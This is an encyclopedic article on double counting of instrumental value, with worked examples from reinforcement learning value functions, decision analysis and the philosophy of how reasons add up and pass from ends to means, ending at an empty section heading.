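# Double counting of instrumental value in planning and decision-making

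## Means, ends and the value of a state

Double counting of instrumental value is an error in adding up what a plan, a resource or a situation is worth. Someone makes this error by counting a benefit once for the thing that finally delivers it and again for the things that led there. It can arise in moral philosophy, cost-benefit analysis, automated planning, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. Recognizing the error requires separating what is worth having for its own sake from what is worth having because of what it brings.

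The *terminal value* of something is the worth it has for its own sake. Its *instrumental value* is the worth it has because of the terminal value it is expected to lead to. A thing can have both, and an observer often cannot tell from a choice which kind motivated it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may hate them and eat them for her health. Whoever plans her meals should serve more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

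### Car keys and chocolate

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). You want chocolate, and a supermarket a mile away sells it. You need to drive there, so you need to get into the car, so you need your car keys, and you put them in your pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. You take the keys out of your pocket and order a chocolate pizza.

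Nothing has happened to the keys. They still open the car, and the car still runs. What has gone is something several steps further on, and for this errand the whole value of the keys hung on it. In another essay, *Lost Purposes* (2007), Yudkowsky calls this a nonlocal dependency: the worth of opening the car door depends on whether there is chocolate in a shop a mile away. (You would not throw the keys away, of course. You may need the car tomorrow. But that is instrumental value drawn from some other end.)

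People easily distinguish means from ends when they are shopping, but Yudkowsky complains that they get muddled when they discuss goals in the abstract. He partly blames English, which uses the same verb in "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin." He first tries to define instrumental things as those we desire strictly on condition of their consequences, and terminal things as those we desire without any such condition. This definition soon fails. He would withhold the penicillin if saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, so his desire for her to live seems conditional on consequences too. Yet it would be odd to conclude that he wants her alive only because no black hole will follow. The natural reading is that he cares about two things for their own sakes, and one outweighs the other.

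So he gives up on English and sets out a small decision system with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or she dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, or don't;
- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a table of probabilities for each outcome given each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3.

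The *expected utility* of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given that action. Penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and doing nothing has 0.3, so the system picks penicillin.

Penicillin has no entry in the utility function, so its whole advantage comes from the probability table. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would change and he would reverse his choice, while the utilities stayed at 1 and 0. A workable test of whether a value is instrumental is therefore whether new beliefs about cause and effect could eliminate it, since terminal values don't depend on those beliefs.

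The distinction between utility, which belongs to outcomes, and expected utility, which belongs to actions, also explains a joke Yudkowsky makes about an imaginary philosopher. The philosopher holds that everyone is selfish, and that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness she gets from believing he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, he answers that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to that decision. Yudkowsky replies "TYPE ERROR", the message a programming language gives when a programmer supplies one kind of data where the program needs another. The philosopher began with a claim about utilities, that the mother cares only about outcomes in her own mind, but switched to expected utility when challenged. Every chooser in the system ranks the chosen action highest, so the mother's ranking doesn't show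 which outcomes she cared about.

An expected utility is an average of utilities, so the two share a unit, and it makes sense to compare the 0.9 of the injection with the 1 of a certain recovery. Yudkowsky likens confusing the two to confusing wind speed with temperature because both are real numbers, which goes a little too far, since wind speed and temperature don't share a unit. But the shared unit also makes the mistake easy, because nothing in the arithmetic prevents anyone from adding the 0.9 to the 1, even though the 0.9 is only a forecast of the 1.

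In a system this simple, instrumental values disappear because each action leads directly to an outcome. They return once the planner represents the events along the way. If some state B tends to lead to C however one arrives at B, a planner who wants C can first find a B that leads to C, then find an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as only a shortcut for computing plans, which works as long as the regularity holds. For example, you need to be inside your car to drive to the shop, but you would not get in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

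### Reward, return and the value function

Reinforcement learning keeps the distinction, but reintroduces the chain of events and assigns numbers to each link. Its standard setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, a situation described fully enough to choose in, and takes an *action*. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

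*Reward*, written r(s), is the number that records the terminal value obtained in state s at one step. Since rewards arrive at different times, the agent needs a rule for comparing early ones with late ones, and the usual rule is a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of rewards along a course of events, discounted in this way:

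r(s₀) + γ · r(s₁) + γ² · r(s₂) + …

In his *CS229 Lecture notes* for a Stanford course, Andrew Ng interprets the discount factor γ in terms of an interest rate when the reward is money, because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state onward, given how the agent will act. That last condition matters. If the agent is never going to walk to the door, the key in its hand is worth nothing. From here on, V with no further label stands for the value under the best policy available, and it satisfies this equation:

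V(s) = r(s) + γ · (expected V of the next state under the best action)

The value of a state is the reward the agent gets there now plus the average value of the next state, slightly discounted, provided the agent chooses well. This relation is called the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. He derived equations of this kind from what he called the principle of optimality in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954). Under this principle, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must form a best plan for the state it produced.

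Both terms matter in Bellman's example of two gold mines. A miner owns one delicate machine. Each time he uses it in the first mine, it either digs out a fixed share of the gold remaining there and survives, or digs nothing and breaks for good; the second mine works the same way, with its own share and odds. The value of choosing the first mine is the probability that the machine survives, multiplied by the sum of the gold it digs now and the gold the miner can expect to dig later from what remains in both mines. No gold is counted twice, because the second amount includes only gold still in the ground after today's digging. The working machine has no separate term because its value to the miner lies entirely in the gold it can dig, which the sum already includes.

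Marklund and colleagues match the two vocabularies by using reward to express terminal goals and value to include instrumental ones. They use long-run average reward instead of discounting, which doesn't affect the match. V(s) includes r(s), so the value of a state covers both the reward the agent gets there and the reward it can get afterward. The purely instrumental part is V(s) − r(s).

### Start, key, door, treasure

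Suppose an agent is in a room with a key that opens a door, and behind the door is a treasure. In *Introduction to RL*, a Stanford lecture, Emma Brunskill (2026) uses finding a key in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example of a decision whose consequences come much later. The version here has four states: start, key (the agent holds the key), door (the agent has opened the door) and treasure. Each step takes the agent from one state to the next. Only the treasure has a reward, which is 10, and the episode ends there. The discount factor is 0.9.

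The values are easiest to find by working backwards from the end. Nothing comes after the treasure, so its value is its reward, 10. The door has no reward of its own and is one step before the treasure, so its value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the same way, the key's value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the start's value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

| State | Reward r(s) | Steps to the treasure | Value V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
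| Start | 0 | 3 | 7.29 |
| Key | 0 | 2 | 8.1 |
| Door | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Treasure | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The value of the whole plan is 7.29, and one reads it off at the start. Computing the return directly gives the same figure: three rewards of zero, then 10 discounted three times, 0.729 × 10. The other numbers in the last column are the same treasure seen from nearer. They rise along the way because the wait gets shorter, and the agent collects nothing at the key or the door. (Some textbooks credit the reward on the move into a state and give the final state a value of zero. The first three values are then 8.1, 9 and 10, and the agent behaves in the same way.)

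The value of a state is an expected value, so it accounts for chance. Suppose the lock jams one time in five, ending the attempt with nothing. The value of holding the key falls to 0.9 × (0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0) = 6.48, and the value of the start falls to about 5.83. The open door is still worth 9, because an agent that has reached it is already past the lock.

A computer can calculate these values without knowing in advance where the end is. In value iteration, a method Ng sets out, it gives every state a value of zero and then recomputes all the values from the equation until they stop changing. Here the first round gives the treasure a value of 10 and leaves the other states at zero. The value then spreads back one state per round, with the door getting 9 in the second round, the key 8.1 in the third and the start 7.29 in the fourth. A fifth round changes nothing.

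### Why an agent computes values along the way

The plan is worth 7.29 and only the treasure gives a reward, so in principle an agent could do without the two intermediate values. It could list every possible sequence of actions, work out the return of each and take the best, which is where Bellman says the classical approach would begin. But two options at each of thirty steps already make more than a billion sequences. And when chance affects the outcomes, a fixed sequence is the wrong thing to look for, because the best fifth action depends on how the first four turned out.

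Bellman's answer was that this approach demands too much information. An agent that knows what to do in its present state has no need to know what it will do later. With the values in hand, it looks one step ahead and moves to whichever state is worth most. Say the agent with the key can also walk back to the start, still holding it, and that this costs it nothing but time. Back there the treasure is again three steps off, a prospect worth 7.29; the open door is worth 9. It goes to the door, and it has no need to think about the treasure to do so, since the treasure is already inside the 9. (Without discounting, both options would be worth 10 and the agent could dawdle for ever.)

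Large plans depend on this kind of short-sightedness. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a long project in which one small step is laying rails for a cart of titanium. An efficient planner can work on the rails without thinking much about what the titanium is for, unless some of the options it is considering could wreck the larger purpose. It then has to look further ahead and check. The entry also uses chess as an example. Strong programs look for the move that makes winning most likely, which sometimes means giving up the queen. They don't have separate components that protect the queen or hold the centre whatever the consequences.

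A stored value can also go out of date. If a thief empties the room behind the door, the reward there drops to zero, and so do the correct values of the door, the key and the start. But an agent working from the old table still has the door listed at 9 and the key at 8.1, and it will keep fetching the key until it recomputes. The shopper who heard the news on the radio recomputed at once, all the way back to the keys.

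## What it means to count a benefit twice

Adding up the last column of a table of values like the one for the treasure is a simple mistake. *Terminal vs instrumental*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, explains that events cause one another, so adding all their instrumental values gives a meaningless number, "because you may be double-counting some value".

*Double counting* means including the same unit of terminal value in more than one term of a total. The table correctly lists the key at 8.1 and the treasure at 10, and an agent can safely compare the key's value with that of something else it could pick up instead. But adding 8.1 and 10 counts the treasure twice, because the key's 8.1 is the value of that same treasure discounted over two steps.

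The definition assumes that borrowed value has a source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) argues for this by asking why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good for their needs to be satisfied, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer has to be "It just is", because if each thing gets its goodness from the next, something at the end must have goodness of its own. So a person who names the help, the satisfied need and the pleasure may have named only one unit of terminal value.

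The same unit can get into a total twice in two ways. One is *along a chain*: the key, the door and the treasure follow one another, and someone credits each of them with the treasure. The other is *across means* that the agent holds at the same time. Suppose the agent picks up a second copy of the key. Either copy opens the door, so each would be worth 8.1 if the agent had only that one. Entering both at 8.1 gives 16.2, yet there is still one treasure behind the door and the agent's prospects are exactly what they were. (A door with two locks, which needs two different keys, raises the further problem of how to divide one treasure between them.)

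### Counting along a chain

For a plan in which nothing is left to chance, the size of the error has an exact formula. Call the states of the plan s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and their rewards r₀, r₁, r₂. In this section V(s) means the value of a state given that the agent follows the plan under discussion, even if a better plan exists. The value of the state at step j is then

V(sⱼ) = rⱼ + γ · rⱼ₊₁ + γ² · rⱼ₊₂ + …

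Someone who treats these values as if they were rewards discounts each one for its position and adds them up:

V(s₀) + γ · V(s₁) + γ² · V(s₂) + …

To see what this sum contains, follow a single reward, the one at step k. From the state at step j it is k − j steps away, so it appears in V(sⱼ) multiplied by γᵏ⁻ʲ. The sum then multiplies V(sⱼ) by γʲ. Together the two factors make γᵏ, and j has dropped out. Every state up to and including step k therefore contributes the same amount, γᵏ · rₖ, which is exactly what the return includes once. There are k + 1 such states, because the numbering starts at zero. Adding over all the rewards gives

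faulty sum = r₀ + 2 · γ · r₁ + 3 · γ² · r₂ + … = the sum over k of (k + 1) · γᵏ · rₖ

A reward at step k enters k + 1 times. The treasure is at step 3, so it should enter four times, and it does:

7.29 + 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.81 × 9 + 0.729 × 10 = 29.16

Each of the four terms is 7.29, the correct value of the plan, so the faulty sum is four times that value. The ratio stays the same when chance is involved, provided one takes averages throughout. With the lock that jams one time in five, the plan is worth about 5.83 and the faulty sum averages 23.33.

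Since the four terms are equal, any one of them would have given the right answer. A planner can count the treasure at the key, at the door or at the treasure itself, as long as the others stay out of the total. When a plan also has rewards along the way, the correct total up to any stopping point j is

r₀ + γ · r₁ + … + γʲ⁻¹ · rⱼ₋₁ + γʲ · V(sⱼ)

That is, add the rewards collected before the stopping point, then add the value of the state there, once.

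People rarely trace their plans to the very end. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, Ralph Keeney calls ends *fundamental objectives* and means *means objectives*, and he lists revenue as a fundamental objective for a pipeline decision. The company presumably wants the revenue for something, but it can stop counting there if it leaves whatever the revenue buys out of the same total. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, says that a decision frame consists of objectives and the alternatives under consideration, and recommends that the two match. On that approach, a manager choosing a pipeline route can treat revenue as an end, while the owners deciding what to do with the profits would have to consider what the money is for.

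### How the error changes a choice

Suppose the agent can go straight to the treasure and arrive at step 1, or delay and arrive later. The treasure is worth 10 whenever the agent arrives, and γ is still 0.9.

| Step at which the agent reaches the treasure | Correct value | Faulty sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 18.00 |
| 3 | 7.29 | 29.16 |
| 5 | 5.90 | 35.43 |
| 8 | 4.30 | 38.74 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 38.74 |
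| 12 | 2.82 | 36.72 |

The correct value falls with every step of delay, so the agent should go at once. The faulty sum rises until step 8, stays level at step 9 and then falls. An agent that maximizes that sum will wait until step 8 or 9 and get less than half the value it could have had.

Delaying from step k to step k + 1 cuts the treasure's discounted value by a tenth but raises the number of copies from k + 1 to k + 2. Going from one copy to two doubles the sum, which far outweighs the discount. Going from nine copies to ten adds only a ninth, and 10/9 × 0.9 is exactly 1, so steps 8 and 9 tie. A more patient agent does worse, waiting until step 98 or 99 when γ = 0.99. With no discounting it never goes, since each step of delay adds another 10.

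The result depends on which values the agent adds up. The figures above use each waiting state's actual value under a plan to dawdle. If the agent uses the values under the best policy instead, every waiting state is worth 9, because the agent could always reach the treasure in one step. The faulty sum for arriving at step k is then 90 − 80 × 0.9ᵏ, which grows with k, so this agent also postpones the treasure for ever, even though it discounts.

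The error can also make an agent choose a smaller, later treasure. A treasure of 7 at step 3 is worth 5.10, while a treasure of 10 at step 1 is worth 9. The faulty sum is 20.41 for the treasure of 7 and 18 for the treasure of 10, so the agent chooses the smaller one.

### When the error is harmless

A choice depends only on how the options rank, so an error that multiplies every option's total by the same factor doesn't change it. For example, if two treasures worth 10 and 12 are both three steps away, their correct values are 7.29 and 8.75, and the faulty sums are 29.16 and 34.99. The agent goes for the larger treasure either way. An error that adds the same amount to every option doesn't change the choice either. An agent that already has the key and is choosing between two doors can add 8.1 to both plans "for the key" and still choose the same door.

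These conditions can easily fail. The factor is k + 1, so it is the same for all options only if their rewards come at the same step. Options of different lengths break this condition, and so does a loop that lets the agent pass a valuable state repeatedly. The wording of a plan can also change the factor. Someone who writes "unlock the door" and "push the door open" as separate stages counts the treasure one more time than someone who writes them as one stage, although the agent does the same things in the same time.

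The agent can usually also do nothing, and the error doesn't inflate the value of that option because it involves no chain of steps. Suppose the agent has to pay 12 at the start before it can look for the treasure. The plan is worth 7.29 − 12 = −4.71, so the agent should stay at home. But the faulty sum counts the cost at step 0 once and the treasure four times, which gives 29.16 − 12 = 17.16. So an error that doesn't affect the choice between two treasure hunts can still make the agent go on one it should skip. The danger is greatest for plans with an early cost and a later benefit, such as most investments.

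A scoring table can double count in a similar way. In Keeney's pipeline example, following safety procedures is a means to good construction, and good construction is a means to fewer accidents. Fewer accidents mean less loss of life and environmental damage. He says an evaluation that includes the fundamental objectives should leave out the means objectives, because including both "would constitute double counting".

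Suppose route A gets 6 out of 10 for protecting life and 9 for cost, while route B gets 8 and 5, and the company gives the two objectives equal weight. Route A wins by 15 to 13. Now an engineer adds lines for procedures, construction and accidents, and each route gets the same score on these as it did for protecting life. Route B now wins by 37 (4 × 8 + 5) to 33 (4 × 6 + 9), even though nobody has learned anything new about either route or decided that safety should matter more. The company could fix the table by giving each of the four safety lines a quarter of the original weight, but deleting the three new ones is simpler.

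### Cases that look alike

Counting two benefits of the same thing is sometimes correct. Suppose you drink coffee in the morning because you like the taste and because it keeps you alert enough to finish your work. If the taste is worth 2 to you and the extra work is worth 3, the coffee is worth 5, because both benefits are real and neither is a forecast of the other.

Aristotle discusses goods of this mixed kind in *From Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, a selection translated by W. D. Ross. He says we choose honour, pleasure and reason both for the sake of happiness and for themselves, since we would still want each of them if nothing came of it. Similarly, if you would still drink the coffee when it had no effect on your work, the taste deserves its own entry. But you would still count the work twice if you listed the coffee at 5 and then added the finished work at 3.

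The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter test proposed by the philosopher G. E. Moore, which is to imagine the thing existing by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. A car key alone in an empty universe would be worth nothing. So would a cup of coffee, because the value lies in someone's enjoyment of it. The total is the same under this test, with one entry for the enjoyment and one for whatever the work achieves.

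Suppose a pocketknife cuts bread at noon, which is worth 3, and frees a boat from a tangled rope in the evening, which is worth 4. The knife is worth 7 that day (ignoring the few hours of delay), because cutting the bread doesn't stop it from cutting the rope. But a coin that could buy either a loaf worth 3 or a ferry ticket worth 5 is worth only 5. Spending it on one rules out the other, so adding them to get 8 counts a benefit that the owner has to give up.

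One can check for double counting by describing a single possible course of events and counting the terminal value in it. You can enjoy the coffee and finish the work in the same morning, and the knife can do both jobs in the same day, so both benefits count in each case. One coin can buy the loaf or the ticket but not both, so adding both would count the coin's value twice.

Reliabilists hold, roughly, that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, and critics ask why this should be worth more than true belief alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* compares the belief to a good cup of coffee, which is no better for having been made in a reliable way. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of the true belief "swamps" the value of how it came about. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, treats it as a case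 where two values don't add together. A reliable process is valuable as a means to true belief, so once the belief is true, the process typically adds no further value.

A reliable coffee machine is still worth owning because it will make another good cup tomorrow, and that cup is a further benefit that should be counted. But this future benefit doesn't help the reliabilist much. On Kvanvig's view, what will probably happen later depends on regularities that might not have held, so it cannot explain a value that belongs to knowledge as such.

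A benefit can also be counted twice when neither item is a means to the other. In *Derivative value*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2021) imagines a clumsy artist who makes a statue out of gold. The statue is worth its weight in gold, but nearly all of that value comes from the gold itself, so the artist has added almost no value to the world. Pruss compares this to mass, since making a ten-pound statue doesn't add ten pounds to the world either. He rightly distinguishes this case from instrumental value, because the statue doesn't lead to the gold. But listing the statue and the gold separately still counts the gold's value twice. Aristotle makes a related point when he says that happiness is not one good among others. If it were, adding even the smallest good would make it more desirable, but he thinks happiness lacks nothing.

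Pruss's harder case is about friendship. When Alice dies, her friends lose something too, and he thinks the loss to the closest of them is nearly as great as Alice's own. Their grief is an event in their own lives, so it seems to count separately, like the second benefit of the coffee. But if "the harm to her friends" only means that somebody they love has died, it may be the same loss as Alice's. Pruss is unsure whether having ten friends gives rescuers any more reason to save a drowning person, and he doubts that a thousand friends would add much more than a hundred. The definition of double counting can't settle this, because applying it requires first deciding whether the friends' loss is separate from Alice's.

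### Leaving instrumental value out

The opposite error is to ignore instrumental value. Suppose the agent at the start can pick up either the key or a coin with a reward of 1, which ends the episode. An agent that compares only the next reward takes the coin, because the coin gives 1 and the key gives 0. The coin's discounted value at the start is 0.9, and the agent has given up 7.29 to get it.

Leaving values out is correct when adding up the rewards of a complete plan, because the sum already includes the treasure. But a sum that stops early, at step j, needs one V at the end to represent all later rewards. Undercounting omits that term, and double counting along a chain adds extra ones. For example, an agent that looks only two steps ahead from the start, without a V at the end, finds no reward and has no reason to pick up the key. If it is given the key, the treasure is within two steps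 and it sets off immediately.

Fear of undercounting a benefit can lead people to count it twice. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky rejects the worry that an agent which cares only about passing on its genes would starve unless its designer also gave it a terminal value for eating. An agent that can work out what food is for will eat, just as drivers open their car doors without valuing open doors for their own sake. An agent that neglects its meals needs to look further ahead. Giving it a terminal value for eating would credit each meal twice, once for itself and once for the offspring it makes possible.

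Keeney leaves means objectives out of the score for the same reason, but he still wants decision-makers to list them. He tells them to consider each means and end separately and ask what would improve it. A pipeline gets no separate points for "Ensure quality construction", but asking how to achieve that objective may lead to a better pipeline than any already being considered.

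## Do reasons for the means add to reasons for the end?

The extra lines in Keeney's pipeline table were easy to spot because somebody had written down which objectives were means to which others. Most people decide less formally, by thinking of reasons for and against. A *reason*, as philosophers use the word here, is a fact that counts for or against doing something, and its *weight* is how much it counts.

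In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair gives the example of a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. The toll has a weight of 25 against crossing, the film 20 in favour and the restaurant 15. Neither outing is worth the toll by itself, but together they come to 35, so you should cross. Nair calls the combined force of several reasons their *accrual*, and the simplest rule for accrual is to add the weights.

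Now suppose the restaurant is closed. The film's 20 falls short of the toll's 25 and you should stay at home. But crossing the bridge also gets you to the cinema, and it lets you buy a ticket. The puzzle is how to keep these facts from changing the answer, given three premises that all look harmless:

1. A reason to pursue an end gives you a reason to take the means to it.
2. The case for an option is the sum of the weights of the reasons for it, minus the weights of the reasons against it.
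3. Reaching the cinema, buying a ticket and seeing the film are three different things, and crossing the bridge is a means to each.

Suppose an evening at the cinema is worth 20 to you. Your reason to see the film gives you a reason to buy a ticket, which gives you a reason to get to the cinema. Crossing the bridge serves all three ends. If each reason passes on its full weight, the reasons for crossing add up to 60, and you would pay 25 for an evening worth 20. Nobody makes this mistake about a film, but it is hard to say which premise is wrong.

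The second premise also has problems. Nair borrows a case from the philosopher John Horty in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but a run in the heat is less unpleasant when it rains. Together, the two reasons may be weaker than either alone. With reasons for belief, two facts that each support a conclusion can even rule it out together. Suppose that out of every 100 parties, John attends 20, Bill attends 20, and both attend only one, because they dislike each other. The chance that exactly one of them comes to a party is 38%. Learning that John is coming, or that Bill is, raises it to 95%, but learning both facts reduces it to zero.

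### Load-bearing reasons

Some philosophers still weigh reasons but count fewer of them. They distinguish *load-bearing* reasons, which contribute weight to an option, from *derivative* reasons, which are reasons only because of their relation to a load-bearing one. The fact that crossing the bridge lets you see the film is a load-bearing reason to cross, while the fact that it lets you buy a ticket is a derivative one. You could still truthfully say that you are crossing to buy a ticket, but that reason adds no weight beyond the film's 20.

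This solves the puzzle only if there is a principled way to tell which reasons are load-bearing. Many theories hold that a fact is a reason because the action would promote an outcome that is valuable or that somebody desires. On these theories, the load-bearing reasons are facts of the form "this action promotes that outcome", one for each outcome that matters. Here only one outcome matters, enjoying the film, so there is one load-bearing reason.

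Outcomes can overlap too. "You enjoy the evening", "you enjoy the evening very much" and "somebody enjoys a Friday evening" are different facts about one enjoyment. A theory that starts from value therefore needs an account of which values are basic. It also has to handle cases such as a gift to charity, where the reason seems to concern the good the gift can be expected to do, which isn't a basic value. A theory that starts from desire has some help from psychology, because we need to know exactly what people want in order to predict what they will do, whatever we think about reasons. But someone who wants to see a particular film and also wants to see some film or other doesn't necessarily have twice as much reason to go.

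Other theories treat reasons as basic rather than explaining them by outcomes. They can still appeal to general principles about what counts as a reason, such as "if an act would relieve somebody's pain, that is a reason to do it." The fact that fits the principle is then the reason that has weight of its own, and whatever explains why it fits is derivative.

The principle needs careful wording. Suppose you can deliver a parcel with one painkiller for Anna and another for Ben. The delivery would relieve somebody's pain, which is a single fact, so the principle as worded gives you only one reason that counts for helping two people. You could reword it to give a separate reason for each person, but a parcel that treats both Anna's toothache and her sunburn would still count only once. The principle therefore has to distinguish between pains as well, but not between remedies, because two pills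 that would each cure the same toothache should count once.

A critic could object that this is just adjusting the principle until it gives the answer we wanted. The defence is that our judgements about which benefits are separate are evidence about which principles are true. That seems fair to me, but it means we can't use the theory to settle a dispute about whether two benefits are separate.

### Two ends across one bridge

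Nair also uses the distinction between derivative and non-derivative reasons, and proposes that only non-derivative ones add up. This explains the running case, because the non-derivative reason against running is the discomfort, and you can assess the discomfort of a hot, wet afternoon directly. It also explains the case of John and Bill, because the news about John supports "exactly one of them will come" only by supporting "John will come without Bill", which the news about Bill rules out.

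But Nair points out that the proposal struggles with the bridge case when the restaurant is open. Crossing is only a means, so both reasons to cross are derivative. The non-derivative reasons are for different acts, watching the film and eating the meal, so no two of them favour crossing. The rule, meant to prevent double counting, therefore excludes both benefits from the case for crossing.

Nair's first repair is to let reasons for different acts add up when you can do both. If the film's only showing and the restaurant's only sitting are both at eight o'clock, you can't do both, so the case for crossing is no stronger than the film's 20 and you should stay at home. When one act makes the other harder but not impossible, Nair suggests weighting the sum by the probability of doing the second act given that you do the first. If you have a 60% chance of getting a table after the film, crossing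 is worth 20 + 0.6 × 15 = 29, which is more than the toll. If the chance is below one in three, crossing is worth less than the toll.

The load-bearing account handles the shared bridge more easily because it is based on how many ends an act serves, even if the act is only a means. Crossing promotes both the film and the dinner, so it has two load-bearing reasons. The fact that crossing gets you into town derives its weight from both, and in that sense it is correct to count it twice. Treating it as a single reason with a weight of 35 would hide the fact that if the restaurant cancelled your table, you would lose 15 but keep the other 20. Still, counting ends is not enough when both events are at eight o'clock, because you can attend only one, so the account also needs Nair's condition.

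### Several ways to reach one end

In the opposite case, one end has several possible means. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, holds that an undefeated reason for an action gives us reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the plans that would make it possible. If you have a reason to be in Oxford, you have a reason to drive, take the train, take the bus or get a lift, but having four options doesn't strengthen the case for travelling.

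Raz treats the steps inside a plan differently from the plan itself. You have a reason to fill the car with petrol only if you are driving. In another example, two films are equally worth seeing and you have time for one. You have a reason to buy a ticket for the first and a reason to buy one for the second, but no reason to buy both. Raz (2005) makes the same point in *Instrumental Rationality*, a reply to critics, where he says that once you act on one such reason, the other lapses.

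This gives the right answer about the agent with two copies of a key, but it assumes that the first copy works. Raz sets aside reasons for taking out insurance, and a second means is often insurance against the first one failing. Suppose catching a train has a weight of 50, each of your two alarm clocks goes off nine times in ten, independently of the other, and you would certainly oversleep without them. Setting one clock gives you a 90% chance of catching the train, and setting both gives you 99%. If weight is proportional to the chance of success, setting one clock has a weight of 45 and setting both has a weight of 49.5. Adding the clocks' separate weights would give 90, which is more than the weight of catching the train.

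Bedke (2017) defends a theory of this kind in *Ends to Means*, on which an action counts as a means to the extent that it makes the end more likely than the agent's worst option would. Each clock alone does 45 better than oversleeping, so to find the weight of setting both, we have to assess the pair as one option.

Probability also matters when a means is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission. He is very unlikely to write the review even if he accepts. A colleague who would write it seems to have more reason to accept, although accepting is equally necessary for both.

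Some means deserve no weight at all. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a doctor is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve the patient's pain. A second drug would cancel the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would therefore help to cause the relief, but the patient would get the same relief without it. Any drawback to giving the second drug, however small, seems enough to decide against it. This suggests that the doctor has no reason to give it, rather than a reason that the drawback outweighs.

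### Which means inherit a reason

A stricter approach to the first premise limits which means get a reason. Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, argue against what they call Liberal Transmission, the principle that a reason for an end gives a reason for every means to it. Suppose you have promised a friend a birthday surprise. Cutting off your hand and giving it to him would keep the promise, so the principle implies that you have a reason to do it. It also implies that a president with a mild headache has a reason to launch a nuclear missile that would kill him, since that would end the headache.

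Defenders of the principle answer that these reasons exist but are so heavily outweighed that mentioning them is misleading. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that we readily say there is a reason to save one painting even when a thousand others are at stake. The missile also still seems to have nothing in its favour, even when everyone agrees that a "reason" may be very weak.

On their alternative, reasons for an end pass to necessary means and to the necessary parts of the best means. Otherwise, a reason for an end gives you a reason to take *some* means to it, but not a reason for each particular means. Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay, had decisive reason to eat a pile of hay without needing a decisive reason to eat the left one.

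Kiesewetter and Gertken deliberately leave open how much weight passes to the means, so they don't solve the adding puzzle. But their version of Liberal Transmission is relevant to it, because it lets only *final* reasons, the ones that don't depend on serving something further, pass anything on. They include this restriction to block the inference from a reason to please a friend, to a reason to buy him a present, to a reason to steal the money from him. The restriction also stops the film from counting three times. There is no final reason to buy the ticket, so buying it adds no reason to cross the bridge, and the reason to cross comes from the film alone.

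Limiting transmission to necessary means would not have the same effect. Crossing the bridge, reaching the cinema and buying the ticket are all necessary, so if reasons can pass from one necessary step to another, all three steps again receive a copy of the reason.

### Whether being good is a further reason

Derek Parfit considered a similar question about a medicine that is the safest, the most effective and the best. Stratton-Lake (2017), in *The Buck Passing Account of Value*, quotes his view that it would be odd to say we have three reasons to take it. Parfit thought that being the best does give us a reason, but a derivative one, because its force comes entirely from the facts that make the medicine the best. The buck-passing account is the theory that to be good is just to have other properties that give us reasons to favour the thing that has them.

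Stratton-Lake doubts that Parfit can treat a derivative reason as a real reason while denying that it adds weight. If the derivative reason has no weight, it is hard to see how it counts in favour of anything, and he compares it to a cause with no causal power. If it does have weight, Parfit needs to explain why that weight doesn't add to the rest. Saying that the derivative reason inherits its weight doesn't help, because people normally inherit what someone else no longer has, and the medicine's safety still has all its original weight as a reason.

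A table of values suggests a solution. The key was worth 8.1 and the treasure 10. Both values were correct and neither reduced the other, but adding them was a mistake because both were valuations of the same prospect. Similarly, "it is the best" could have a weight, provided that this weight is a valuation of the same benefits that safety and effectiveness describe. This requires giving up the idea that every weight is a separate amount to be added to the total, and Stratton-Lake thinks Parfit's own conception of a reason commits him to something close to that idea.

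On Stratton-Lake's preferred model, the answer depends on what you know. Muddy tyre tracks leading to a garage are a reason to think that a car is inside, and so that someone is at home. Once you see the car through the window, the tracks give you no further reason to think that anyone is in. Similarly, a pharmacist's remark that a medicine is good gives you a reason to take it when you don't know why it is good. Once you learn that it will bring down your fever, and that this is all the pharmacist meant, the remark gives you no additional reason to take it.

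### A means that is part of its end

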